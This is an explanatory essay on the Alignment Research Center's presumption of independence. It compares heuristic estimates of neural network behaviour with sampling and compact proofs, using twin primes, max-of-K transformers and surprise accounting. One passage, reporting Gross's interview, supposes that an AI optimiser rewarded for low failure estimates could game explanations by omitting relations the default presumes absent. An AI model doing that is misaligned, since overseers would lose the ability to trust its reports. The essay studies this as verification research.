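# Treating unexplained noise in neural networks as random by presuming independence

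## Estimating a network's average behaviour by argument instead of sampling

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as a picture or text in numerical form, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights describe the function completely, but a list of millions or billions of numbers explains very little. Researchers who analyse such a network usually explain only part of its computation. Many small differences remain between what their explanation predicts for some part of the network and what that part computes. These differences are called error terms, and researchers often refer to them together as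 noise.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, proposes handling that remainder with a presumption of independence. An estimate may treat the unexplained terms as averaging to zero and as unrelated to one another until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. However, a trained network is deterministic. Its weights are fixed and the same input always gives the same output, so chance enters only through the choice of input. It therefore takes some care to define what is being estimated and what "unrelated" means for parts of a fixed function.

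### The target and the usual way to estimate it

Let f be a network with known weights, followed if necessary by a scoring rule, so that f(x) is a single number. The target is E[f(x)], the probability-weighted average of f(x) over inputs x from a specified distribution. If f(x) is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is on x, then E[f(x)] is the average loss. If f(x) equals 1 when the output has some forbidden property and 0 when it does not, then E[f(x)] is the probability of a forbidden output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write this second case as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where M is the model and C is a formal test of its output. In both cases, the weights and the input distribution determine the target exactly, but it is hard to compute because there are so many inputs to add up. A text of 20 tokens (words or pieces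 of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions.

The standard way to estimate the average is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the results. If σ is the standard deviation of f(x), meaning the typical distance of a single value from the true average, then the sample average is typically off by about σ/√N. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many runs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use the same rule as their baseline, by which a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² samples when σ is of order one. The number of input variables, the network's depth and its internal workings affect the error only through σ. Caflisch, in a survey of Monte Carlo methods, calls the technique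 robust because its accuracy depends on only the crudest measure of the problem's complexity.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a forbidden output has probability p, the chance that N samples contain no example of it is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). At N = 1/p that chance is still 37 per cent, and for much smaller N it is close to 1. Seeing no example in N samples shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that p is below about 3/N. If N is far below 10¹⁰, the sample average will almost always be 0 whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton note, although the first is ten billion times the second.

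Estimating a small probability by sampling also takes far more runs than seeing the event once. For p = 10⁻⁹, three billion runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one example, but estimating p to within 10 per cent takes about a hundred billion. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which deals with the chance that a model reproduces a given passage almost word for word, likewise reports that reliably estimating a small probability takes orders of magnitude more computation than detecting it. To obtain reference values for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, Wu and Hilton ran small language models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, which would produce an output at the bottom of that range only about four times. Methods that steer the sampling towards the rare inputs can do much better, provided that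 a search can find such inputs.

Probabilities this small matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. At a billion requests a day, an output with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about once a day.

### Estimates that rest on arguments

Sampling treats the network as a black box, even though the analyst has its weights. Wu and colleagues compare this to estimating a definite integral by evaluating the function at random points, which is unnecessary when a formula for the answer exists. An exact formula is usually infeasible for a neural network, so the hope is to reason from the weights to a good approximation.

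Reasoning of this kind needs a few notions from statistics. The mean of a quantity X is its average value E[X]. The covariance of two quantities records whether they tend to lie above their means together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])].

It is positive if they rise and fall together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if neither tendency prevails, in which case the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying out the brackets gives an identity that holds without any assumption:

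E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Independence is stronger than zero covariance. Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change any probability about the other, so P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) for every event A about the first and every event B about the second.

Suppose two units in a network, X and Y, each output 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half. The mean of their product, E[XY], is 1/4 if they are independent, 1/2 if they always switch on together, and 0 if they never do. Each unit's mean is 1/2 in all three cases, but the covariances are 0, 1/4 and −1/4. Someone who knows only the two means therefore has to assume a value for the covariance to estimate E[XY]. The presumption of independence is the rule of using zero when nobody has worked out the actual covariance, which is determined by the two units and the input distribution.

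*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) applies such a rule to SHA-256, a standard cryptographic program that outputs a string of 256 bits, to estimate the probability that a random input produces 256 zeros. If we treat the inputs to every operation inside the program as independent, essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we also treat the output bits as independent, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶. This argument takes a few lines, while sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs just to distinguish that probability from 2⁻⁵¹², more than any computer will ever perform. The argument is not a proof, though, and a cryptographer could overturn the estimate by finding a hidden regularity in the program.

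A heuristic argument is a chain of reasoning that yields a best estimate without a guarantee, and that further arguments can revise. Christiano and colleagues explain what it would take to make this notion precise by comparing it with proof. A proof verifier is a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof of it, and returns true, false or no verdict. It returns no verdict until it receives a valid proof or disproof, however strong the other evidence is. A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which is the best guess given those arguments. With no arguments, it returns a default. A verifier needs only one proof because a valid proof settles the question. An estimator accepts a set of arguments because one may raise the estimate while another lowers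 it, and the result has to reflect both. Both programs only process the proofs or arguments they receive and do not search for new ones.

ARC uses a small example to show how the output should change: estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the default estimate for the sum of the twenty digits is 90. Computing the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. Computing the sixth digit of √102, which is 4, lowers it back to 90. The actual sum is 78. The default estimate's error of 12 is unremarkable, since sums of twenty random digits typically differ from 90 by about 13.

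By this definition, a program that runs Monte Carlo sampling is also a heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues say. They want a narrower class, which they call deductive. These estimators work forwards from the definition of a function to its behaviour, and do not infer the behaviour from a sample of it. Suppose that a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms and that a thousand of them, picked at random, all equal 7. Someone reasoning from samples will conclude that nearly all the terms are 7. A deductive estimator corrects its values for those thousand terms and leaves its guess about the rest unchanged. This often makes its estimate less accurate, but Christiano and colleagues want the estimate to come with a reason. Sampling would give the same answer if somebody had scrambled the program beyond recognition without changing its outputs, so the answer does not explain why the program behaves as it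 does. They admit that they cannot formally define the distinction between deductive estimation and sampling, and they do not know of any estimator with all the properties they want.

In *ARC paper*, a short outside summary, Jenner (2022) places heuristic arguments somewhere between interpretability research and formal verification. Interpretability research tries to make a network understandable to people, whereas a heuristic argument only has to be something a machine can check. Heuristic arguments also give up the certainty of formal verification in the hope of being much easier to find.

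### Twin primes

The presumption of independence is clearest in number theory, where it is explicit and mathematicians have had a long time to look for cases where it fails. A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One problem is to estimate how many such pairs (x, x + 2) there are with x up to some large N.

By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of x + 2. Nobody knows how to calculate exactly the probability that both are prime, but if we presume that the two events are independent, it is about 1/(ln N)². The expected number of twin prime pairs up to N is then about N/(ln N)², which grows without limit as N increases. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many twin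 primes, though no one has proved that there are.

The estimate can be corrected, most importantly for parity. If x is a prime greater than 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Odd divisors lower the estimate. For two unrelated numbers, the chance that neither is divisible by 3 is (2/3)² = 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because they always leave different remainders on division by 3. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corresponding factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36, and later factors quickly approach 1. Together with the doubling, the factors for all odd primes multiply the original estimate by about 1.32. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction remains for large N, and the available counts of twin primes agree with the conjecture.

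The only two consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the original argument, applied to the pairs (x, x + 1), predicts infinitely many. Each number has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so presuming independence gives N/(ln N)² pairs and, again with probability 1, infinitely many of them. This is the same reasoning as for the twin primes, with the same means and the same presumption. The two estimates differ only after we account for divisibility by 2, which doubles the estimate for twin primes and reduces the estimate for (x, x + 1) to zero.

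Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a heuristic estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. The simple argument predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A random process would occasionally produce such a surplus. The second, which they call defeasibility, is the possibility that a new consideration overturns the estimate altogether, as it does for x and x + 1. The argument's probabilities cover only the first kind of error, so even a probability of 1 can be completely wrong.

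The presumption of independence predates its use on neural networks. The mathematician Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set in 1936, and Terence Tao, also a mathematician, stated the rule in nearly its present form in a 2012 blog post: events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should be expected to behave as if they were independent. Christiano and colleagues credit Tao and do not claim that the rule is new. Their contribution is to ask for a formal system that applies it. They say their interest in such a system comes ultimately from machine learning, where they hope to estimate the probability of failures too rare for sampling and to find out why a model makes its predictions.

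In a network, the two events become two error terms. Estimating E[f(x)] from a partial explanation requires the average of the left-over terms and, because later layers combine them, the averages of their products. A thousand error terms form 499,500 pairs. Each pair has a definite covariance over the input distribution, but in practice nobody has calculated more than a few of them. Presuming independence sets the rest to zero. For twin primes, experts looked hard for relations between x and x + 2 and found corrections of about 30 per cent. For x and x + 1, the estimate fails because one of the two numbers is always even. With the error terms of a trained network, usually no one has looked for such relations, and the weights that produced the terms came from a long optimisation, not a random draw. Treating these terms as zero on average and unrelated to one another therefore needs a justification.

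## What noise costs a proof and what it costs a heuristic explanation

One argument for presuming independence is that, without it, an analyst may be able to prove only a loose limit on the total error. Suppose an analyst has explained most of what goes into one of a network's output scores, and 10,000 error terms remain. The analyst knows only that each term lies between −0.01 and 0.01 on every input. A proof based on this information alone has to allow for an input on which every term equals 0.01, so the best limit it can give on their sum is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

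Presuming that the terms average to zero and are uncorrelated gives a much smaller figure than the worst case. A term that never exceeds 0.01 in size has a variance of at most 0.0001. The variances of uncorrelated terms add, so the sum of 10,000 such terms has a variance of at most 1, and therefore a standard deviation of at most 1. In general, n terms of size at most s can reach ns in the worst case, but under this presumption their sum has a standard deviation of at most s√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n. This requires zero covariances but not full independence.

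If the right answer's score leads the others by 5, an error of 1 or 2 does not change the network's answer, so the network is nearly always right if we presume independence. The proof's limit of 100 on the error leaves open the possibility that the network is always wrong.

The analyst could try to prove that the terms are uncorrelated. That would require either calculating about 50 million covariances or finding a general reason why they vanish. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a lack of structure is notoriously hard to prove. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, because nothing seems to favour any digit, but no one has proved it. ARC gives a similar example from image networks, where a unit that detects curves feeds into a later unit. To guarantee anything about the later unit, a proof would have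 to rule out any third unit that cancels the signal. Researchers who study these networks normally assume that no such unit exists unless somebody finds one.

A proof can use independence that is part of the set-up. For example, if a network's inputs are drawn independently, a proof can show that freakish combinations of them are rare. But it can't simply assume that error terms inside the network are independent, because they are all functions of the same inputs.

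### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation proofs require for networks small enough to test on every input. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task called max-of-K with K = 4. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the networks answer 99.92 per cent of them correctly on average. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy without running every input.

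Each of their proofs consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument proves that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, the program runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. At the other, it does nothing and returns zero. A compact proof gets a useful bound with far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

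To shorten the proofs, Gross and colleagues first had to work out how the networks operate. Each network has one attention head, a component that gives every input position a weight and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions, with the weights adding up to 1. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The rest of the network contributes very little. When Gross and colleagues removed one of the remaining parts, the effect of a number's position on the attention it receives, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

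By the usual standards of interpretability research, that test shows the part is unimportant. The test is not enough for a proof, because deleting a part only shows what happens when its values are zero, and its actual values are not zero. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage.

The exhaustive check takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that uses only the fact that the network succeeds by attending to a single number takes about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent, compared with an actual accuracy above 99.9 per cent. The number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is the number of different values an input can take. Proofs that avoid this cubic growth need about 2²¹ operations, but the best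 of the main variants guarantees only 70.2 per cent. The versions that save the most operations as networks get larger guarantee about 28 per cent, and at this size they save no further operations.

Some of the loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds between 0 and 5 to a score, depending on the input, and another part always subtracts the same amount, so their total effect is zero. A proof that bounds the parts separately allows the first to add 0 while the second subtracts 5, although no input does both. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving what the two parts share into one of them before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2 per cent bound drops to 34.9 per cent. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the same difficulty with attention weights. A bound that treats them separately can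 raise one to its maximum and lower another to its minimum, even if the resulting weights no longer add up to 1. In both cases, the remedy depends on knowing a relation between the parts, and noise is what remains when nobody knows of one.

### How small errors grow

The clearest example in the work of Gross and colleagues is a single error term. To calculate how much attention one number pays to another, the network in effect multiplies four matrices, or tables of numbers. Almost all of the result follows one pattern, more attention to larger numbers, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. They removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and were left with four matrices that look like noise. The proof needs a limit on how far the product of these leftovers can favour one number over another, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. For one of the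 networks, they calculated this limit in several ways:

| Method | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 (the true value) |
| Double the largest entry of the product | about 2 |
| Multiply part of the way and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest amount by which each matrix can stretch a vector | about 43 |
| Bound every step without multiplying any matrices | 97.06 |
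| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

In his slides for a talk, the Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), Gross uses the true value of about 1.8 and the step-by-step bound of about 97 to illustrate the problem. The bound is more than fifty times too large because it ignores signs. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of positive and negative terms that largely cancel. For a row of numbers a and a matrix B, the bound uses the inequality

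largest difference within aB ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest difference within row k of B).

Taking the absolute value |aₖ| removes the minus signs, so the terms can no longer cancel. Multiplying four matrices takes three such steps, so the proof loses the cancellation three times. For the same network, a proof guarantees an accuracy of 63.5 per cent using a limit from the third row of the table, but only 29.3 per cent using the step-by-step limit.

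Presuming independence gives a much smaller estimate than the proof's bound from the same information. The overall size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes of the four leftover matrices multiply to 1,932, and these sizes alone prove only that the product's size is at most 1,932. But if the entries average to zero and are unrelated, each of the three multiplications adds up 32 terms that partly cancel, which reduces the expected size by a factor of √32. The estimate is then 1,932/32^1.5, or about 10.7. The true size is about 12, so the estimate is about 11 per cent too low, while the bound is about 160 times the true size. This is only one small network, and the calculation estimates the typical size of an entry, whereas the proof needs the largest difference. Whether the leftovers of trained networks generally behave this way has to be tested empirically.

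Multiplying the four matrices would give the exact answer, and doing so takes little compute for a network this small. Most networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, so there is no single product to compute. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation a person could follow for why small errors don't build up across layers. They suggest that one way forward may be to replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

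### What has followed

Researchers have since written compact proofs for other small networks, including ones that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and more general group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) summarises this work and reports that these proofs also give non-trivial bounds, and that more detailed explanations of a network again lead to better bounds. According to the paper, the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

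In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross called the problems that involve randomness the biggest ones to solve. He described two kinds of noise and, for each, a possible way to change the network to suit the proof. Some noise does nothing anywhere in the network, and further training might suppress it. Other noise is a side effect of circuits that do useful work elsewhere, so one cannot simply remove it. He compared this second problem to random directions in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular and so hardly interfere with one another, though verifying this requires checking every pair. He suggested rearranging the network so that the directions follow a system, which would make the limit on their interference easy to prove.

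Gross was also applying compact proofs to crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to describe the activity of all of a model's layers at once using a limited set of features. He expected the bounds for a language model to be almost certainly vacuous, so he planned to measure only how much the features interact and set aside the part of the proof that tracks how errors spread. He regarded that part as reflecting the difference between the worst case and the random case. Used this way, the proof is mainly a tool for evaluating explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise classes compact proofs as a method of judging how accurate and simple an explanation is. The noise still goes unexplained. In another set of slides, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross remarks that most existing work glosses over small noise, and asks whether we even want an explanation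 of it.

### A heuristic estimate for the same task

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) estimates the accuracy of a max-of-K network instead of bounding it. The network reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64, which gives about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Accuracy here means soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

Wu's method makes a separate estimate for each possible value of the maximum, then averages the estimates. It summarises the distribution of every uncertain quantity by ten numbers, which are the means of the lowest tenth of its values, the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, it presumes they are independent, applies the operation to all 100 pairs of these numbers, sorts the results and condenses them into ten numbers again.

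The raw attention scores need no presumption. Once the maximum and the last number in the sequence are given, Wu can calculate the distributions of these scores from the weights, exactly except for the rounding into tenths. He first presumes independence when the head converts scores into attention weights. The weight on the maximum has the form

X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉),

where X comes from the score of the maximum and the Ys come from the scores of the other nine numbers. He treats all ten as independent. He does so again when he multiplies the weight on a number by what the head copies from it, when he adds up the contributions to each output score, and when he turns the 64 scores into a probability.

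Some of these presumptions are plainly false. Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one number means less on the rest. The weight on a number is also related to what the head copies from it, since both depend on the number. A proof that ignored these relations would still give a true bound, though a looser one, whereas an estimate that ignores them is wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction.

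In this case the errors are small. Wu estimates the network's soft accuracy at 0.99992 and the measured value is 0.99990, so the estimated error rate is 0.008 per cent instead of 0.010 per cent. On 100 copies of the network damaged by adding random noise to every weight, his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. He measured the true values on 10,000 random inputs per copy, which is accurate to about half a percentage point, so sampling error does not explain the excess. Dividing the distributions more finely lowers the estimates, so rounding may cause some of it. Wu says he did not use the results to choose between versions of the method, and that it has few settings to adjust.

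An estimate takes about three seconds on Wu's computer. Checking every input would multiply the work by more than fifty for each number added to the sequence, whereas the running time of Wu's method hardly depends on the sequence's length. It does grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, as it does for the proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy. The main advantage of presuming independence by default over that proof is therefore a more accurate estimate. This comparison is loose, because Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers, allowed repeats, and counted only whether the top answer was right. The task is also too easy to show any advantage over sampling, since 10,000 random inputs were enough to provide the true values. Wu's estimator does show that an estimate derived from the weights, with independence presumed at many steps, can come much closer to a network's true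 accuracy than the available proofs do.

### Surprise accounting

If an analyst may call any unexplained term noise, it is tempting to call everything noise. ARC proposes surprise accounting to put a price on this. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

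The first part counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if we accept the explanation. These correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those, they are in the same units, so we can add them. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit's top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through a tree of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each input, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

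The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Noting that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and 256 TRUE outputs, each with probability 3/4, together take 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

Next, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. At the eight inputs, a NOT gate appears in one half exactly when it is missing from the other, and everywhere else the halves match. This makes the two inputs of the final gate slightly anticorrelated, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78. The pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and takes 15 bits to specify, so the total is 16 + 91.17, or 107.17 bits, which is hardly any improvement.

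Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Combined with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes the bottom half always compute the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output. The seven pairs of gates add 7 bits to the explanation and no surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits. This last explanation is also a proof, although ARC does not require explanations to be proofs. For a cryptographic program like SHA-256, ARC expects no explanation better than treating the output as random.

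In the example, the explanation that mentions only the last gate treats all the other gates as random. This adds nothing to the surprise of the explanation, but it leaves the behaviour of those gates unexplained. As a result, 106 of the 107 bits are in the surprise that remains, and removing that surprise took 22 bits of further structure.

Noise adds little surprise to a heuristic explanation if the network would behave the same way with random values in its place. Suppose the sum of the same 10,000 error terms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently for each of the 16.8 million inputs of the max-of-four task. If the network still answers correctly with any error up to 5, each input has about a 6 in 10 million chance of failing, and seeing no failures carries only about 14 bits of surprise. If it tolerates errors only up to 1, about 32 per cent of inputs should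 fail. Seeing no failures would then carry about nine million bits of surprise, which would be overwhelming evidence that the terms are related in some way the analyst has missed.

The number of bits depends on what the circuit is compared with. Noticing an OR gate adds one bit of surprise only if AND and OR were the two equally likely possibilities; with four equally likely kinds of gate, it would add two. For a neural network, someone has to decide what a random network would look like before measuring how surprising the real one is. Surprise accounting therefore still requires a judgement about noise, but makes that judgement explicit.

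An accurate estimate can also be a poor explanation by this standard. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, and if they match there is no reason to look for a better explanation. For his max-of-K network, Wu takes the amount of optimisation to be roughly the number of parameters, about 8,500. He has not done the full calculation, but strongly suspects that his estimator's total surprise exceeds this. The estimator takes whole distributions directly from the weights, and a version with less surprise would have to predict each distribution by default and count only the difference from the real one. ARC has since tied explanation more closely to estimation. In *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained models, explaining a model amounts to estimating its loss from its internal workings.

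### The reply from the side of proof

ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Defenders of proofs can answer that a bound doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what counts as noise. The arguments of Gross and colleagues hold for every possible set of weights, so a mistaken interpretation of a network makes the bound looser but not false. If some or all of the 10,000 error terms turn out to be linked, the limit of 100 still holds, but the standard deviation of 1 may be far too small, and nothing in the estimate itself would show this. ARC proposes to search for structure until the estimate is robust, but it has no agreed test of when a search has been thorough enough.

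In the interview with Filan, Gross gave further reasons for starting with proofs. Mathematicians have long agreed on what a proof is and how to combine proofs, and a proof does not require assuming that different procedures are independent. He also wants a standard that a powerful optimiser cannot game. If an AI system explained another network, people might struggle to judge the explanations, but they could still check the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. This matters more as explanations become automated, because an optimiser rewarded for low estimates of failure would benefit from omitting the relations that the default presumes absent.

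The weakness of this reply is that a true bound may be useless. A guarantee of 28 per cent accuracy does not distinguish an excellent network from a bad one, and the gap comes from a single layer in which the attention weights are the only non-linear step between matrices. Gross said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, but his proposals for dealing with noise include heuristic arguments and sampling as well as further training.

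In his view of heuristic arguments, which he says is not ARC's, one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and, for the parts where proof fails, assume randomness by default or use some form of sampling. The presumption of independence would then apply only to terms where people have looked for structure and not found it. But there would be no guarantee for the network as a whole, because a conclusion that relies on the default at any step is an estimate, even if the other steps are rigorous.

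## Mean-zero, uncorrelated, independent and Gaussian are different assumptions

Calling part of a network "noise" can mean several different things. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who once did a three-month work trial at ARC, discussed this in a comment on Hilton's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*. He described heuristic arguments as a way to point at part of a system and say "we are treating this as noise". He added that an analyst might also say that two parts are statistically independent, or that the components are as independent as they can be, given some set of observations. Hilton called the comment probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations.

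An analyst who treats error terms as noise may be assuming that they average to zero, that no two are correlated, that they are jointly independent, or that they follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Joint independence means that learning the values of some terms does not change the probabilities for the others. An estimate that needs one of these assumptions can fail when only another is true.

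### What follows for a sum of error terms

In the earlier example, 10,000 error terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01, feed into an output score where the right answer leads by 5. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are related, so if every term averages to zero, the total does too. Nothing else follows from the mean-zero assumption. For example, the terms could all equal 0.01 on half of the inputs and −0.01 on the other half, so the total would always be 100 or −100.

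Small departures from a zero mean add up. If each of 10,000 terms averages 0.001, the total averages 10, which is twice the right answer's lead. Independence does not prevent this, because it only makes the fluctuations around the averages cancel.

The size of those fluctuations depends on the covariances:

Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = Σ Var(eᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs.

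If every pair is uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and the total has a standard deviation of at most 1. But there are about 50 million pairs, so even weak correlations matter. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If each term has a standard deviation of 0.01 and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1 to about 10. Detecting a correlation that small in a single pair takes tens of thousands of inputs.

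Even correlations of exactly zero do not rule out very large errors. Suppose there are 10,000 terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. On 9,999 inputs out of 10,000, exactly half the terms, chosen at random for each input, are positive, so the total is zero. On the remaining input, all the terms have the same sign, with positive and negative equally likely. The slight negative correlation between terms on ordinary inputs exactly offsets their agreement on the rare ones, so every pair is uncorrelated overall and the total has a standard deviation of 1. Yet on one input in 10,000 the error is 100, the largest possible.

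Joint independence makes such an alignment almost impossible. The table shows how much each assumption limits the chance of an error of 5 or more in either direction. The second limit comes from Chebyshev's inequality and the third from Hoeffding's.

| Assumption about the 10,000 terms | Chance that the total reaches 5 or −5 |
|---|---|
| Each averages to zero | up to 100 per cent |
| They are also uncorrelated in pairs | at most 4 per cent |
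| They average to zero and are jointly independent | at most about 7 in a million |
| Their total is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | about 6 in 10 million |

These differences matter for one of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) aims, which Michael Winer describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) as breaking a model into simple pieces that cannot conspire against the analyst. He adds that many of ARC's algorithms express an estimate as a combination of terms that are uncorrelated as far as the analyst knows. Zero correlation is enough to control the estimate's mean squared error, but as the example of the rare inputs shows, the pieces can still occasionally all push in the same direction.

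Winer also gives an example from number theory, the Liouville function, which is 1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. To estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, one can presume that its values average to zero and that values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, but the second presumption remains unproven. Winer says that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture. However, the hypothesis is only known to imply that the sum of the first N values grows hardly faster than √N. Uncorrelated values would produce a sum of about that size, but some correlated values could too.

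### Products and non-linear functions

A network does more than add. For the average of a product of two error terms, zero covariance is enough. It is not enough for the average of a more complicated function of the two. Let Z be a standard normal variable, which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both Z and Z² − 1 average to zero, and

Cov(Z, Z² − 1) = E[Z³] − E[Z] = 0,

because positive and negative values cancel. The two are uncorrelated, although Z determines Z² − 1 completely. If a later step multiplies Z² by Z² − 1, the average result is E[Z⁴] − E[Z²] = 3 − 1 = 2. Presuming independence gives E[Z²] × E[Z² − 1] = 1 × 0 = 0.

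Variables can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips that take the values 1 and −1, and let C = AB. Learning the value of one of the three doesn't help predict either of the others, so every pair is independent. But ABC = A²B² = 1, so E[ABC] = 1, whereas presuming that all three are independent gives E[A]E[B]E[C] = 0.

Christiano and colleagues consider the problem of extending the presumption coherently, for instance from information about pairs to a guess about three events together, the largest difficulty that separates formalising heuristic arguments from formalising proofs. One possible rule uses cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. For three quantities X, Y and W,

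E[XYW] = E[X]E[Y]E[W] + E[X]Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W) + E[W]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, W).

Here κ is the third cumulant, the part of the three-way average that the means and covariances do not account for. Third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, and Wu and colleagues describe them as measuring how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Setting an unknown κ to zero therefore extends the default from two quantities to three. For A, B and C, the true value of κ is 1.

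This rule can also give impossible answers. A random whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, each with probability 1/3. No two of these events can happen together, so each pair has a covariance of −1/9. Setting κ to zero then gives a probability of 1/27 − 3/27 = −2/27 that all three happen at once. Christiano and colleagues report that their estimator, which tracks selected correlations in a circuit, often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

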